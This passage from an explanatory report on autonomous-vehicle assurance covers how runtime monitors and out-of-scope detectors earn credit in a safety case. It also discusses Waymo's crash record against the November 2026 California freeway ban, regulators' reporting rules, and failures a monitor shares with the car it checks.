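Let f be the failure rate established in testing and u the share of uses outside the scope. Let d be the share of in-scope failures that a monitor flags, and c the share of out-of-scope uses that it flags. The network meets the target if

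f(1 − u − d) + u(1 − c) ≤ 0.002

The monitor for out-of-scope use is a simple check of the car's satellite position. If half of all out-of-scope uses happen outside Germany and the check catches 99% of those, then

c = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The check gets no credit for the other half. Each row of the table adds one consideration to those above it.

| Consideration added | Highest failure rate the network may have in testing |
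|---|---|
| Testing alone, with every use inside the scope | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope | 0.0015 |
| A monitor flags at least 30% of missed signs | 0.0021 |
| The location check flags 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.0015 |

The two monitors could allow the vehicle to meet the target when it would otherwise fail. But wrong labels on one test image in a thousand cancel the whole gain, so a monitor is a poor substitute for careful testing.

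The formula covers only whether the rest of the car receives a warning and leaves out false alarms. The assurance case needs separate evidence that the car responds safely to the warning and remains usable.

### Why a learned detector gets no figure

Kläs and colleagues think a developer can justify 0.495 because "outside Germany" is a condition engineers can define in advance. Records from existing cars show how often people drive across the border, and experts can estimate how often the position check would fail.

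A learned detector is supposed to recognise anything outside the scope, including things nobody has thought of. The developer has plenty of images from inside the scope to measure the detector's false alarms, and can compare two detectors on the same collection of strange images. But no collection represents every unknown input, so Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate. They recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but leave them out of the calculation.

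A defender of learned detectors could reply that the figure for the location check also depends on the unknown. Engineers can test the 99%, but the 50% requires an estimate of how often the car leaves its scope for every other reason, including unforeseen ones. If those other cases are three times as common as the experts assumed, the location check catches only about a quarter of out-of-scope uses. A network that had barely passed with a failure rate of 0.0025 would then have a total probability of dangerous failure of about 0.0025, a quarter above the target. Kläs and colleagues accept that statistics alone usually can't supply these estimates, and ask experts to be pessimistic.

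A developer could also claim credit for a learned detector one condition at a time. If snow inside Germany made up 10% of out-of-scope uses, and tests on a representative sample showed that the detector flagged at least 80% of snowy images, the developer could add 0.08 to c.

This reply seems right for conditions that someone can name and sample, whether the check is a written rule or a neural network. It doesn't help with unforeseen cases, which are the main reason to install a learned detector. Dang and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since examples of other threats didn't help them choose a threshold for a new one.

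### Waymo's crash record

Operating data can test an assurance case's predictions about how a car will perform. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear collisions. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

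An independent study reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept those serious enough that a person would probably have called the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

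The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers their injury rate. This probably explains only part of the gap in injuries. Waymo's cars were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, a measure that depends less on how many people are on board.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the average driver does. The figures don't directly show how the cars compare with the careful and competent driver of British law, which is a higher standard. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in other safety work, but can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The company uses its own safety case to judge whether the cars are safe enough before it releases new software, and doesn't treat its crash figures as proof that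 they are.

### The November 2026 freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating cars without a human on any freeway in the state. The department found that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

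Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that the California halt was the company's second there in 2026. As of 18 November the ban was still in force, though the cars continued to drive on ordinary streets. Waymo has to show the DMV that it has fixed the problem before the ban ends.

The ban and the crash figures concern different roads, so they don't contradict each other. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its cars didn't carry passengers on freeways without a driver during the IIHS study period. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of how a car handles a closed lane at 100 km/h.

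Crash figures and violation counts also measure different things. Crash figures count harm, whoever caused it. A Waymo car that stops lawfully at a red light and gets hit from behind adds to the crash count, while one that drives through a row of cones without hitting anyone does not. A violation count would include only the second car. Most of the 20 autonomous vehicles in the Chinese field test crossed lane markings illegally, but their crash rate cannot be inferred from that.

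The absence of injuries also says very little when there are only a few incidents. Suppose that a car entering a construction closure has a 1% chance of hitting a worker, which would be an appalling risk. The chance that three cars enter and nobody is hurt is still

0.99³ = 0.97

A regulator that waited for injuries would probably have to wait for dozens more incursions, and a worker would pay for the evidence.

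A serious argument against the ban is that passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway may travel with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's freeway record is similar to its record in cities, some of them will be hurt. But the published comparisons can't establish that. The DMV also had a more specific reason to act, since similar incidents had happened on 18 May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the November incidents followed earlier "restrictions and corrective actions". The same kind of failure had recurred after an attempt to fix it, as it did with the school buses.

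In an assurance case, that recurrence counts against the claim that the cars recognise closed lanes and stay out of them, even if the overall crash rate is low. Compliance is therefore most useful as an early sign of risk when the rule protects people who are rarely in the way, such as road workers.

### Which standards regulators use

California applies several standards of normal behaviour at once. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026) describes a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" that police can send to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. According to Inside Global Tech, officers could issue these notices from 1 July 2026, and manufacturers must respond within 72 hours.

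The notices record an officer's roadside judgement that the car broke traffic law, so they are a useful check on a legal monitor inside the car. If an officer reports a red-light violation but the monitor recorded a green light, either the officer or the car's perception was wrong, and the manufacturer has a specific case to investigate.

Other parts of the rules depend on what the system can handle. Companies that tested cars in California used to report every disengagement, or every time the autonomous mode was switched off, even as a precaution. They now have to report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV argues that the old reports included too many routine events unrelated to safety. The change is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it relies more on the company's judgement. If a test driver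 takes over early because the car seems to be drifting, the company has to decide whether the driver prevented a failure or was only nervous.

Manufacturers must also report hard braking and cars that get stuck, and submit a safety case before deploying cars commercially. The draft rules required this case to cover malfunctions, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations, and to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

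The DMV can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a fleet drives. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Both powers change the conditions in which a car may operate, sometimes mid-trip. A monitor with a map and a list of permitted roads can apply such a change at once. A detector trained on Waymo's past freeway driving would still treat the freeway as normal the day after a ban.

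UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre. These records mainly help investigators determine whether the person or the system was driving. The newer UN regulation expected in 2027 goes further and adopts a standard close to that of a careful and competent driver.

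In its more technical guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor whether a model's inputs stay within the limits for which they have established its performance, including the range and distribution of values. This combines checking the operational design domain with checking resemblance to recorded data. Both gave weak results in Dario and colleagues' runway tests, which is a reason not to expect too much from this monitoring alone.

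### Failures that the monitor shares with the car

A monitor adds less to the case for trusting a vehicle if it tends to fail at the same time as the system it checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate components may depend on the same software, communication links, calibration or power supply.

Suppose a car's driving software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, the car makes one unflagged error every 10,000 hours. Now suppose that half of the dangerous errors come from a camera fault that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% of all errors, so an unflagged error occurs about every 1,800 hours. The monitor still catches 90% of the errors that don't come from the camera fault, but unflagged errors occur more than five times as often as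 they would if the failures were independent.

The method of Kläs and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They take the images on which the network failed, about 200 in their example, and count how many the monitor flagged, which was 85, rather than multiplying two separate failure rates. The count includes the effect of any weakness the network and monitor share, provided the test images include it. If every test image came from a clean, working camera, the count provides no evidence about a dirty one. The developer also has to repeat the count after every update to the network.

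A failed monitor can be hard to notice because it raises no flags, just like a working monitor on an uneventful drive. Engineers can check for this by regularly feeding the monitor a test input that should raise a flag. Giving the monitor its own sensor and power supply would help with faults that could otherwise affect both it and the driving system, at extra cost. None of these measures helps if engineers have given the monitor the wrong standard for normal behaviour, because it will pass every test while checking for the wrong thing.

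### Who controls the logs

Most of the evidence in an assurance case comes from the company that wants approval. American companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but IIHS found that they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies. California's new rules require mileage data, which should provide some of this missing data there.

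The IIHS researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicates and other unsuitable records from the crash reports. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to have reported to the police. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they warned that nobody can keep reading crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow.

Logs from anomaly detectors would be even harder to compare, because the developer chooses both what counts as normal and the threshold for flagging an anomaly. A company could halve its reported anomalies by raising the threshold, without changing how its cars drive. Retraining the detector on last year's flagged scenes would have a similar effect. Publishing raw counts would also penalize a company that looked harder for problems than its competitors.

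A regulator could avoid some of this by setting one standard for reporting while leaving developers free to choose the detectors that control the car. For example, every company might have to run the same published formula for stopping at school buses and report its violations per million miles. For serious incidents, investigators also need the sensor data so that they can apply a different standard later. At the 5 gigabytes a second that Saxena and colleagues give for a well-equipped car, 30 seconds of data is 150 gigabytes before compression. A company could store that much for a few hundred incidents a year, but hardly for every false alarm, so which raw data it keeps still depends on what someone decided in advance to count as abnormal.
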